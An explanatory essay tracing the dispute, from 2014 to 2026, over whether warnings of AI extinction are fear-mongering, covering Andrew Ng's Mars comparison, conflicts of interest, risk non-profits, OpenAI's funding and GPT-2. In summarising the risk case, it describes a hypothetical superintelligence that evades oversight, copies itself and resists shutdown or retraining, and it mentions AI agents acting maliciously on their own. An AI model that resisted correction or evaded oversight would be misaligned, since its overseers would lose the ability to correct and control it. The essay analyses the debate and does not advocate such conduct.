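# Are Warnings of AI Extinction Fear-Mongering? The Dispute Between Researchers and Risk Advocates, 2014–2026

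## The three questions in dispute

On 17 September 2026 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said on Bloomberg TV that warnings of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) are "much more science fiction than science". Ng helped start Google Brain, a research group at Google, and the online-course company Coursera. NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science* reports that he also accused the tech industry of stoking such fears to gain publicity and shape regulation. He had dismissed these fears for more than a decade. In February 2015 Robohub's *The case against killer robots* pointed readers to an interview in which he compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

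The warnings come from risk advocates, who argue in public that AI could destroy humanity and that society should act on the danger. Some run frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable AI models. Others are scientists who don't run one. Sceptics like Ng think the danger is negligible, too remote to act on, or harmful to dwell on.

People on both sides tend to answer three questions at once: whether the risk is real, whether warning about it does any good, and whether those who warn or those who dismiss the warnings stand to gain from what they say.

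Ng answered all three questions in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, a few pages written for a US Senate forum. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, dates the statement to December 2023. Ng saw no plausible path from AI to extinction. He thought the talk of it was already doing harm, because it put students off the field and used up the limited time that Congress and the White House have for AI. He also listed those who profit from it: large companies that want rules to keep competitors out, non-profits that raise money to fight "phantoms", and individuals who collect speaker fees. He did allow that some of the worried are sincere. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter in September 2026. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports that he gave doomsday a "0% chance" and questioned the motives of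 the AI leaders who talk about it. Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*, reports that he called the predictions "hurtful".

People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) discusses Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus thinks that will not happen and that the constant attention to it has made things worse. Yet he defends Coxon against attacks on his character and values Coxon's account of what staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. Marcus therefore agrees with Ng about the danger, at least by 2030, and about the effect of the warnings, but does not conclude that Coxon was acting in bad faith.

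Someone who believes AI could cause extinction could still oppose public warnings about it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, for example, argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2024) that talk of extinction makes AI look immensely powerful, which encourages investment and fuels a race to build it. Sceptics more often complain that the warnings distract from harms AI does now. Testing that claim would require measuring where attention and money go, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, finds that the claim lacks empirical support. Constantin points out that a single recital of the European Union's AI Act names both the practical risks Ng wants put first and the loss of control he dismisses. This suggests that European lawmakers considered both, but it is weak evidence of how regulators divide their time.

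### The case for the risk and the grounds for doubt

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bristow and colleagues note that researchers who study AI's present harms also use the phrase for threats to the existence of particular people or communities, so two people can disagree about "existential risk" while talking about different things.

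The case for the risk starts from a hypothetical superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Nobody knows how to write down everything people want in a form that such a system would reliably follow, so it may pursue a goal its makers did not intend. It would then have a reason to resist being switched off or retrained, since either could keep it from reaching that goal, and it might succeed because it is more capable than the people trying to correct it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* outlines a scenario in which such a system evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown, and then cripples infrastructure or develops biological weapons. AI systems might also help build their own successors faster than people can understand them, which would leave little time to notice a mistake. None of this requires an AI system to be conscious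 or to hate anybody. The Axios article describes another route to catastrophe, in which people who want a weapon use an AI system that follows their orders.

Sceptics doubt this at several points. In the 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng saw no realistic path from the software of the day to machines that "turn evil", and thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, still held in 2026 that AI is not qualitatively different from earlier technological revolutions, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). Others expect many chances to intervene before any disaster, or think that the real trouble lies in familiar human failings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* considers both of these arguments and finds neither strong enough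 to justify setting the risk aside. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collect many more objections, including that the danger is too far off, that it is too uncertain to prepare for, and that other problems matter more. Their list is useful, but their assessment of the objections is partisan, since they are risk advocates and sort them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved".

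Some of the disagreement is about timing. Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and then mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously and on their own. Risk advocates can accept that judgement because their argument concerns future systems. The recent cases do not refute the sceptics either, since an agent can misbehave and still be far from able to cause human extinction.

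People in the field often state their view as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The estimates Axios has collected vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has said 10–25% and Elon Musk around 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10–20%, but adds that anybody who gives such a figure is "just making a wild guess". The estimates also refer to different events, since some people mean literal extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

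Ng's Senate statement contains a worked estimate, and it is worth following because it shows where the disagreement sits. He took one scenario, split it into three steps and gave each a probability:

- a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000
- the other leading systems fail to spot it and stop it: less than 1 in 100
- it gains the means to kill every human: less than 1 in 100

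Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 10,000,000 over a century. Ng called the exercise hypothetical and some of his assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk in this scenario was vanishingly small.

Multiplying the three numbers is valid if each is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. A risk advocate would object that a system able to evade every other leading system is probably also unusually good at getting hold of weapons, so the last step may be far likelier than 1 in 100 once the second has occurred. The result also depends almost entirely on the inputs. With 1 in 10 at each step the answer is 1 in 1,000, and a result of 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, needs about 46% at each. Neither Ng nor the people who give frightening numbers have data for their inputs. Ng's figure also covers only one route to extinction, and a full estimate would have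 to add the others.

### What a motive can show

A conflict of interest is a stake in money, career or standing that could bias what someone says, even if they don't lie. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He names five things to look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thinks it reasonable to trust an unbiased expert over a clearly biased one when the layperson has nothing else to go on.

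He supports this with a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. Readers therefore learn something from knowing who paid for a report, but the gap does not show which of the favourable reports were wrong. Companies may, for example, have funded the drugs most likely to work.

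Sceptics most often allege a stake in regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules to serve themselves and not the public. In the scenario Ng describes, large AI companies play up the fear, lawmakers respond with licences or heavy reporting duties, and the large companies can afford to comply while new entrants and open-source developers cannot. He calls this pulling up the ladder. Bristow and colleagues add that companies can also gain without any new law, since talk of extinction makes their products look powerful and their jobs look important. A firm could get all these benefits even if its staff sincerely believed the warnings and the warnings were true.

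Motive therefore cannot show whether the risk is real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* calls it a circumstantial ad hominem to reject a position because it serves the interests of the person who holds it. Its example is a factory owner's study showing that his pollution is within the law. The study may be sound even though it serves his interests. The standfirst to Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* comes close to this mistake when it describes extinction by AI as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Even if the industry did impose the story, a reader would still need another reason to think it false.

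Motive does matter when a listener has to take someone's word. The essay *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* distinguishes doubting a statement that rests on a person's word from replying to an argument. Coxon's report of what his former colleagues believe rests on his word, so his honesty and access are relevant. The reasoning about a system that resists correction doesn't depend on who presents it, because anyone can check the steps. The p(doom) figures also rest on the speaker's word. If they are gut feelings, as Hinton says, a listener has little to examine except the person, and the same is true of the inputs to Ng's calculation.

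Goldman's test separates people only when their interests differ, and nearly everyone prominent in this dispute has a stake in it. Amodei's company sells AI models and might gain from rules that hamper smaller rivals. Huang's company sells the chips used to train such models and would lose from a slowdown.

### Who is arguing

Five rough camps take part.

- Risk advocates inside the labs build the technology and warn about it. Amodei and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, were both asking the industry to pace its development in September 2026. The suspicion of regulatory capture falls mostly on this camp.
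- Risk advocates outside the labs include Hinton, Yampolskiy and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's concern about machines with "preservation goals" of their own.
- Researchers who think the danger remote include Ng and LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now the founder of AMI Labs.
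- Critics of present harms study bias, surveillance, the treatment of workers and the power of technology companies. Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a non-profit, belong here.
- Investors, executives and officials who oppose regulation or a slowdown include Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and President Donald Trump, who has called concerns about AI "a hoax", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. The investor Steve Eisman shares their disdain and suspects the labs of manufacturing a crisis to get regulation that would shelter them from competition.

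The sceptical researchers, the critics of present harms and the opponents of regulation agree on little except their dislike of the warnings. Ng and LeCun think AI is a powerful and mostly beneficial technology. Bender denies that "AI" refers to a coherent set of technologies at all, and in UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026) she describes the term as a way of asking venture capitalists for money. The three groups can still sound like allies. AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes LeCun calling fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous", followed directly by Myers West, who finds more rhetoric than grounded analysis in much of the talk.

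Critics of the extinction warnings also disagree with one another about what governments should do. Ng opposes rules on AI models themselves, but in his Senate statement he asks for regulation of applications such as medical devices and for more transparency from the largest platforms. Zuckerberg thinks competition and legal liability already give the labs enough reason to be careful. The critics who focus on present harms want much stricter rules. Bristow and colleagues find that these critics and the risk advocates support many of the same policies, and that both groups believe technology companies usually fail to take responsibility for AI seriously.

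## 2014–2018: Andrew Ng's Mars comparison and the replies to it

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that superintelligent machines might cause a catastrophe and that work on preventing one should start early. The physicist Stephen Hawking warned the same year that an advanced AI could redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that humans evolve too slowly to compete. Elon Musk also warned about AI, comparing its development to summoning a demon.

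In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit with Hawking and Musk on its scientific advisory board, published an open letter on AI. The four-paragraph letter asked for research on how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls, not for a ban or a pause. A twelve-page document listed the topics, which included how to keep control of a superintelligence but also self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and the economic effects of lost jobs. More than 150 people signed the letter at first, and Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* lists Yann LeCun, already a prominent sceptic, among the signatories.

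Some of the press coverage was much more sensational than the letter. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, a Popular Science contributor writing as malachiorion (2015) accused technology reporters of getting it wrong on purpose. This coverage helps explain Andrew Ng's remarks over the next two years, when he was mostly responding to the popular picture of the danger.

### From killer robots to evil superintelligence

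In early 2015 Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, spoke at the Re-Work Deep Learning Summit in San Francisco. Garling (2015) interviewed him there for *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, and afterwards asked him by email whether AI was a threat. Ng replied, without mentioning Mars, that fears of "evil killer robots" were overblown, because software can become more intelligent without coming closer to sentience, the capacity to have experiences. He was more worried about work, and gave the example of 3.5 million American truck drivers whose jobs self-driving cars might affect.

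The comparison appeared in full that February, in the Fusion interview that Splinter now hosts. Ng imagined a Mars colony hundreds of years from now, so overpopulated that pollution was killing people. To anyone who asked how he could not care about those deaths, his answer was that working on the problem today isn't productive. He felt the same about AI turning evil, which he said might be hundreds or even thousands of years away. Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, quotes another version from 2015 in which Ng makes the points about sentience and Mars together.

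In December 2015 Ng repeated the overpopulation comparison, with Alpha Centauri in place of Mars, at a symposium during NIPS, the main machine-learning conference. Krakovna (2015), one of the symposium's organisers, reports in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that he also endorsed long-term safety research, saying it wasn't his cup of tea but that someone should be doing it. Early in 2016, in an answer to the Quora question *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he wrote that "evil superintelligence" was not worth worrying about and that he saw no realistic path from AI to a threat to humanity. In March 2016 he spoke about killer robots again, at a conference that Higginbotham (2016) covered for Fortune in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He had no objection to committees that study the subject, as long as he didn't have to sit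 on one. A year later, at Stanford, he talked of "evil AI killer robots" and again saw no clear path to sentience, according to Lynch (2017).

Ng spoke of killer robots, sentient machines and superintelligence more or less interchangeably, but the terms refer to different dangers. A killer robot can be a weapon that does exactly what its owner wants. A sentient machine might be harmless. A superintelligence is defined by its ability, whether or not it has experiences or wishes anyone ill. Treating these as one danger caused confusion by 2017, when 116 technology figures asked the United Nations to ban lethal autonomous weapons. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) cites Ng's comparison as a dissenting view. But autonomous weapons need neither sentience nor superintelligence, so a remark about machines turning evil in the distant future doesn't address the case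 for banning them. Ng may not have had weapons in mind.

Ng's complaint about the warnings also became harsher. In 2015 he told Garling that the hype was an "unnecessary distraction" from the threat to jobs. In his Quora answer he claimed that the hype was already leading policy makers to misallocate resources to "a phantom", a word he used again in his 2023 Senate statement. At Stanford he said that people were using the hype to "whitewash" job displacement, and that Silicon Valley needed to own up to the jobs it would destroy. Unlike "distraction", "whitewash" suggests a motive, so Ng seems to have begun at this point to question the honesty of the warnings as well as their usefulness.

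Lynch's account contains no evidence for the whitewashing charge and no names. The open letter counts against the charge, since the research topics included managing job losses. The best-known risk advocates of 2015 were therefore raising the subject themselves, although technology companies in general may still have been more comfortable discussing robots than redundancies. Retraining may well be the right policy, but Ng had a stake in it because his company, Coursera, offered online courses. In his Quora answer he hoped that such courses, including Coursera's, would be part of the solution to job losses, and at Stanford he proposed that governments pay unemployed people to study.

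### Testing the comparison

Overpopulation on Mars is silly to worry about today because it is centuries away, nobody could do useful work on it yet, and the colonists would see it coming. If AI differs in any of these ways, the comparison is much weaker.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thought Ng's Mars comparison was the wrong one. In a reply that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he points out that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already devote enormous resources to making AI more capable. He says their work is more like planning to resettle all of humanity on Mars without thinking about air, water or food. He had used the same argument in his lecture slides, and he answered a range of dismissals in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re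 Wrong*, an article drawn from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

Russell is right that the danger he describes would follow from the field achieving its own goal, unlike overcrowding on Mars. But his version assumes that the ship will fly, and Ng doubted that the methods of 2015 led to human-level AI at all. A sceptic could add that engineers would work out the air supply while building the ship, since nobody would board it otherwise. That argument holds for AI only if its makers would notice a comparable problem before deploying it.

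#### Was the problem distant?

Ng had technical reasons for thinking so. He told Fusion that translation systems had been trained on far more English and Chinese than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so human learning must work very differently. In his Quora answer he added that nearly all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled, and that such examples are limited. These are good reasons to doubt that the systems of the day were close to human-level AI, but they don't justify expecting it to take centuries.

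Ng argued at NIPS that even superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, can't see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless, an argument that also undercut his own long forecast. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, replied that somebody who knows nothing about the world after five years can't rule out human-level AI in twenty. LeCun was more careful at the same meeting. He compared progress toward human-level AI to crossing mountains in fog, where some peaks are visible and an unknown number are hidden. A traveller who can't tell how many peaks remain has no basis for saying either "ten years" or "hundreds of years".

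The case for worrying about AI depended less on how soon it would arrive than Ng supposed. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that his argument did not require a big breakthrough to be near, and Russell thought there were probably decades in which to plan. In his slides, Russell asks when people should start worrying about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. Work must begin by 2036 if a defence takes 30 years to build, but can wait until 2061 if it takes five. Nobody knew when powerful AI would arrive or how long it would take to prepare, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that making AI safe might take longer than making it powerful.

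#### Could anyone do useful work early?

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made this objection better than Ng did. In an interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, he compared designing specific safety mechanisms for human-level AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. An airbag engineer needs to know roughly how fast the car goes and where the passengers sit.

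Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, recommended several research problems at NIPS, including interruptibility (building a system that people can stop safely) and containment (limiting what a system can reach). Both are relevant to learning systems of many designs, so Littman's objection applies less to them than to a safety device for one particular machine. They also seem less speculative now than they did then, given the misbehaving AI agents that Axios described in 2026. This suggests that at least some people had picked relevant problems, though it doesn't prove that the work of 2015 made later systems safer.

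Ng's position was softer than his comparison. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion of the Fusion interview ("UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI), a commenter notes that Ng only said he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. He could still have thought that someone else might. But another participant replies that Ng chose to compare it to a problem that would be absurd for anyone to work on.

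#### Would there be enough warning?

Blumenthal and colleagues quote a version in which Ng adds that "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". This is plausible for overpopulation on Mars, because a population grows over generations and anyone can count it.

Russell's favourite answer was a story from physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction, the process behind nuclear reactors and bombs. The story shows that a leading expert can dismiss a possibility in his own field just before someone finds a way to achieve it. But it is only one case, and Russell picked it because of how it ended. In AI, experts have also often overestimated progress, and LeCun complained in 2013 that hype had killed the field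 four times in five decades. Szilard's idea also took some years to become a design for a weapon.

The disagreement was about how suddenly AI might improve. David McAllester, a machine-learning researcher who took the risk seriously, expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to provide an excellent test bed for methods of control. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted him in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a compilation published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, but was himself worried about a "hard takeoff", in which a system improves so fast that events are out of control before people can respond. If McAllester was right, there was little danger in waiting to prepare. In a hard takeoff, waiting could be catastrophic because the preparation would have to be finished already. Neither view had much evidence behind it in 2015.

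#### Did it matter whether machines became sentient?

Ng was right that intelligence and sentience are different, but the difference supports the risk advocates' case. In 2016 the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger they had in mind comes from badly specified objectives and does not require a malevolent consciousness. They credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960. Participants in the forum discussion objected to the word "evil" for much the same reason.

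The weakest part of Ng's case is his point about the lack of any path to sentience, which would be reassuring only if the danger depended on sentience. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) reports Littman's dismissal of computers "suddenly waking up", which has the same weakness. But the popular fear that both men were answering did exist. When Oren Etzioni, another sceptical AI researcher, replied to Dafoe and Russell, he welcomed their agreement that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

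### How far apart the researchers were

LeCun's position was more complicated than the press usually reported. He described questions about machines overtaking people as "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". In a talk summarised in the forum discussion, he agreed with Musk that human-level AI would raise important issues once it was near. He thought people should discuss the risk but not act on it yet, because there was some risk, but less than the public believed. When asked to clarify, he said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people still needed to design precautions and establish guidelines, as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering was widely used. Designing precautions is a kind of action, so he did not distinguish sharply between discussing the risk and acting on it.

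Alexander compiled his list because he was tired of articles, including the Fusion interview, that quoted Ng and LeCun as though they spoke for the whole field. He gathered statements of concern, or at least of serious interest, from researchers including Russell, McAllester, Legg and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. He argued that there was not much of a controversy because, as he read them, both sceptics and believers wanted a couple of bright people to start on the problem and did not want anyone to panic or ban AI research.

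His best example is Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom headlines presented as unworried. Horvitz doubted that the virtual receptionists of the day could lead to something that takes over the world, and compared the idea to expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he also thought the stakes were high enough to justify time and effort, even if the chance of such an outcome was small. Ng's remarks at NIPS and his tolerance of committees fit the same pattern.

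Alexander was sympathetic to the risk advocates and chose the names himself, so his list can't show how common their view was. A later Slate Star Codex post on a survey of AI researchers pointed out that popular accounts often confuse when AI will arrive with how dangerous it will be. The evidence that the two sides shared common ground is stronger, because it comes largely from the sceptics' own words. But it was easy to agree while nobody was asking for much. A few researchers with modest grants didn't threaten any company's plans, and Alexander thought calls to ban AI research were idiotic. When well-known researchers called for a pause in 2023, the two sides no longer had that common ground.

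Some people thought that even worrying about AI was a mistake. Evans (2015), in *The Great AI Swindle*, called a preoccupation with superintelligence "the smart person's Kool Aid". Despite the title, his opening charge is foolishness rather than fraud. He grants that superintelligent machines might be dangerous but argues that other risks this century are more pressing and more probable. In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker went further and argued that fear of hypothetical disasters is itself dangerous. If he is right, false warnings do harm, so anyone who issues a warning has to consider the damage it might do as well as the disaster it might prevent.

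Funding figures from these years allow a partial check of this. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a charity evaluator's review, lists a $10 million donation from Musk for research, two institutes with budgets of about $1 million a year each, and a couple of newer organisations. Google had paid about $500 million for DeepMind alone in 2014, so the warnings were not taking much research money away from other work in AI. The figures don't measure the time officials spent on the warnings or the anxiety the public felt, which we would need to know to test Ng's complaint about policy makers and Pinker's argument.

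### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet refute Ng's forecast of "hundreds of years", which included an "I don't know", but the reasons he gave for it now look weaker. Labelled examples stopped being the main limit once language models learned mostly from unlabelled text. Ng had hoped for this change in his Quora answer, where he called unsupervised learning exciting because far more data is available for it. Legg's forecast, which Alexander quoted in 2015, has done better so far. He expected an AI boom around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress. He also expected human-level AI by the mid-2020s and added that many people wouldn't accept that it had happened, and people still dispute whether it has.

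METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled person would need, before a model fails at it more often than it succeeds. GPT-4, released in 2023, reached a few minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, reached at least 16 hours. METR considers its present tasks unreliable beyond that point. These results make it hard to keep treating advanced AI as a problem for a distant century, but they do not settle the argument about extinction, because an AI can be good at such tasks and still be nowhere near able to overpower humanity.

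Some of those who warned had also expected more time. Russell once thought there were probably decades to plan. Around 2021, he told an interviewer that his concern was not a "visceral fear" and resembled how he felt about climate change. Asked again in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he said the danger "feels quite a lot closer". Yoshua Bengio, now one of the best-known risk advocates, has moved further. AI Impacts, which collects statements by prominent researchers, quotes him as unconcerned about the warnings from Musk and Hawking, and LeCun cited him to support the view that there was "quite a bit of time".

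## 2015–2022: Organisations founded by people who warned of the risk

By 2017, some of the people who warned about AI had founded organisations. Some were non-profits that study or publicise the danger and depend on donors who share their concern. Another was OpenAI, a lab that set out to build advanced AI safely and later became a company. Warnings can help a non-profit convince donors of the danger, and can help a company persuade investors and customers to believe in its product.

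### Non-profits and their donors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is the oldest of the non-profits. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the creation of superintelligence. He then came to think that a superintelligence would be dangerous by default, and the institute began working on how to make one safe. So he can hardly have invented the danger to launch the institute, although its staff later depended on donors who took the danger seriously.

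The Future of Life Institute received its first large gift in January 2015, days after publishing its open letter, when Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reproduces the announcement, in which Musk said that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them. His reasoning was somewhat circular, because he already advised the institute that had published their letter.

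The institute invited proposals from researchers and used the money to fund 37 projects, including $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control, according to Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge expected most of the gift to go to technical research (CSER, 2015). University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports that CSER shared a £1 million grant with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Musk was an adviser to CSER too. The field was so small in 2015 that overlaps like this were hard to avoid, and nothing suggests that Musk made money from them. But few of the people awarding the grants had any reason to ask whether the risk was worth studying.

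Ng's later complaint about non-profits that raise money to fight phantoms points to a real conflict of interest. A non-profit that concluded the risk was negligible would lose its purpose and probably its donors, so few are likely to reach that conclusion. A malaria charity has the same incentive, but anyone who doubts its claims can look up how many people malaria kills. No such figures exist for AI extinction, so motives matter more. More non-profits followed, including the Center for AI Safety in 2022, which later backed a California bill on AI.

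### OpenAI and the Open Philanthropy grant

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. OpenAI (2015) argued in its founding announcement that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading lab that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The founders thought that a lab with no investors to repay could concentrate on doing good. Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and others committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

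In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. According to its account of the decision, *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The grant was only 3% of what OpenAI's first donors had committed, and Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for it depended on the partnership with OpenAI.

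Open Philanthropy explained that it gave so much to OpenAI, a lab that was building the technology, and not to groups that only studied the danger, because work on AI risk would matter most if AI transformed the world within about 20 years. In that case, it expected OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations that did no cutting-edge AI research. It also hoped that a leading lab would make safety research more respectable and offer better careers to people who wanted to do it.

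According to a disclosure at the end of the page, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff also reviewed the page before publication.

Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers allow for it but doesn't remove it. On the same page, Open Philanthropy says that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria, based largely on the views of its technical advisers. It doesn't say which advisers it asked. If they included Amodei and Christiano, then OpenAI employees helped to judge whether OpenAI was a suitable recipient. That judgement has held up well, since both labs stayed at the front of the field. It was much harder to judge whether funding one of them would make AI safer, and friendship could more easily have swayed that answer.

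Some people who took the risk seriously criticised the grant. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that, by his count, it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI wanted the endorsement more than the money, and that the two organisations were mainly lending each other credibility. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled a more casual arrangement, in which Altman was happy to have Karnofsky on the board but did not need to sell him a seat. Another commenter pointed out that it is hard to show what difference any one board member made.

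### From donations to investors

Karnofsky was still on the board in March 2019, when OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. The non-profit would control the new company and receive any return above a fixed cap. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

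The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times what they put in. TechCrunch calculated that somebody who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after the investment had returned $1 billion. Until then, the investor had the same reason to want growth as an investor in any other start-up. A restructuring completed in 2025 removed the cap and left the non-profit foundation with 26% of the company, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*.

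The change gave critics a more serious conflict of interest to point to. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, argues that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, helps OpenAI attract investment, customers and staff. He thinks profit was a consideration from the beginning, even though the lab had no clear business model. The founders' forecast is some evidence against this, because they expected to spend little of their $1 billion for years, which suggests they had not foreseen how much money they would need. By 2019, however, they were asking investors for billions to build something they had described as potentially very harmful.

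### GPT-2 and the charge of a publicity stunt

On 14 February 2019, less than four weeks before it announced the new structure, OpenAI presented a language model called GPT-2. It had been trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent text. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released a paper and a version less than a tenth as large, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

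OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists possible misuses of its GPT-2 model: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. The list does not include human extinction. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to gain time for a discussion about when to publish such work.

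Many headlines reduced the story to an AI too dangerous to release. According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator*, OpenAI later said that it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but had not been sure it was safe, and that it was concerned about text generators in general.

Many researchers were annoyed. In a tweet that Packt Hub reproduced, Mark Riedl said OpenAI had benefited in three ways: the work was good, keeping it secret made it look better while stopping others from replicating it, and OpenAI got to talk about saving the world. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* quotes Zachary Lipton as saying that the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how unremarkable the technology was. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies.

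Matt Gardner, another researcher, accused OpenAI of blowing the story up on purpose, because journalists had seen the results early, under an embargo, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. The embargo is weak evidence of this, since The Next Web notes that such embargoes are normal. The Next Web puts more blame on OpenAI's email to reporters, half of which described GPT-2 and half the ethics of releasing AI models in general. This made it easy to conclude that GPT-2 in particular was dangerous.

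There is also evidence that the concern was sincere. Nearly a year earlier, OpenAI had written in its charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard (2019) pointed out in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the lead author of a major report on malicious uses of AI now worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the decision. Howard had helped develop some of the methods behind such models and had also warned about their misuse. He agreed that GPT-2 was no great technical leap, but said it had amazed every layperson he had spoken to, and he thought people rarely prepare for a threat until they can see it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* also defended the decision, arguing that researchers should consider how others might misuse a model before releasing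 it.

#### Who could have afforded a copy

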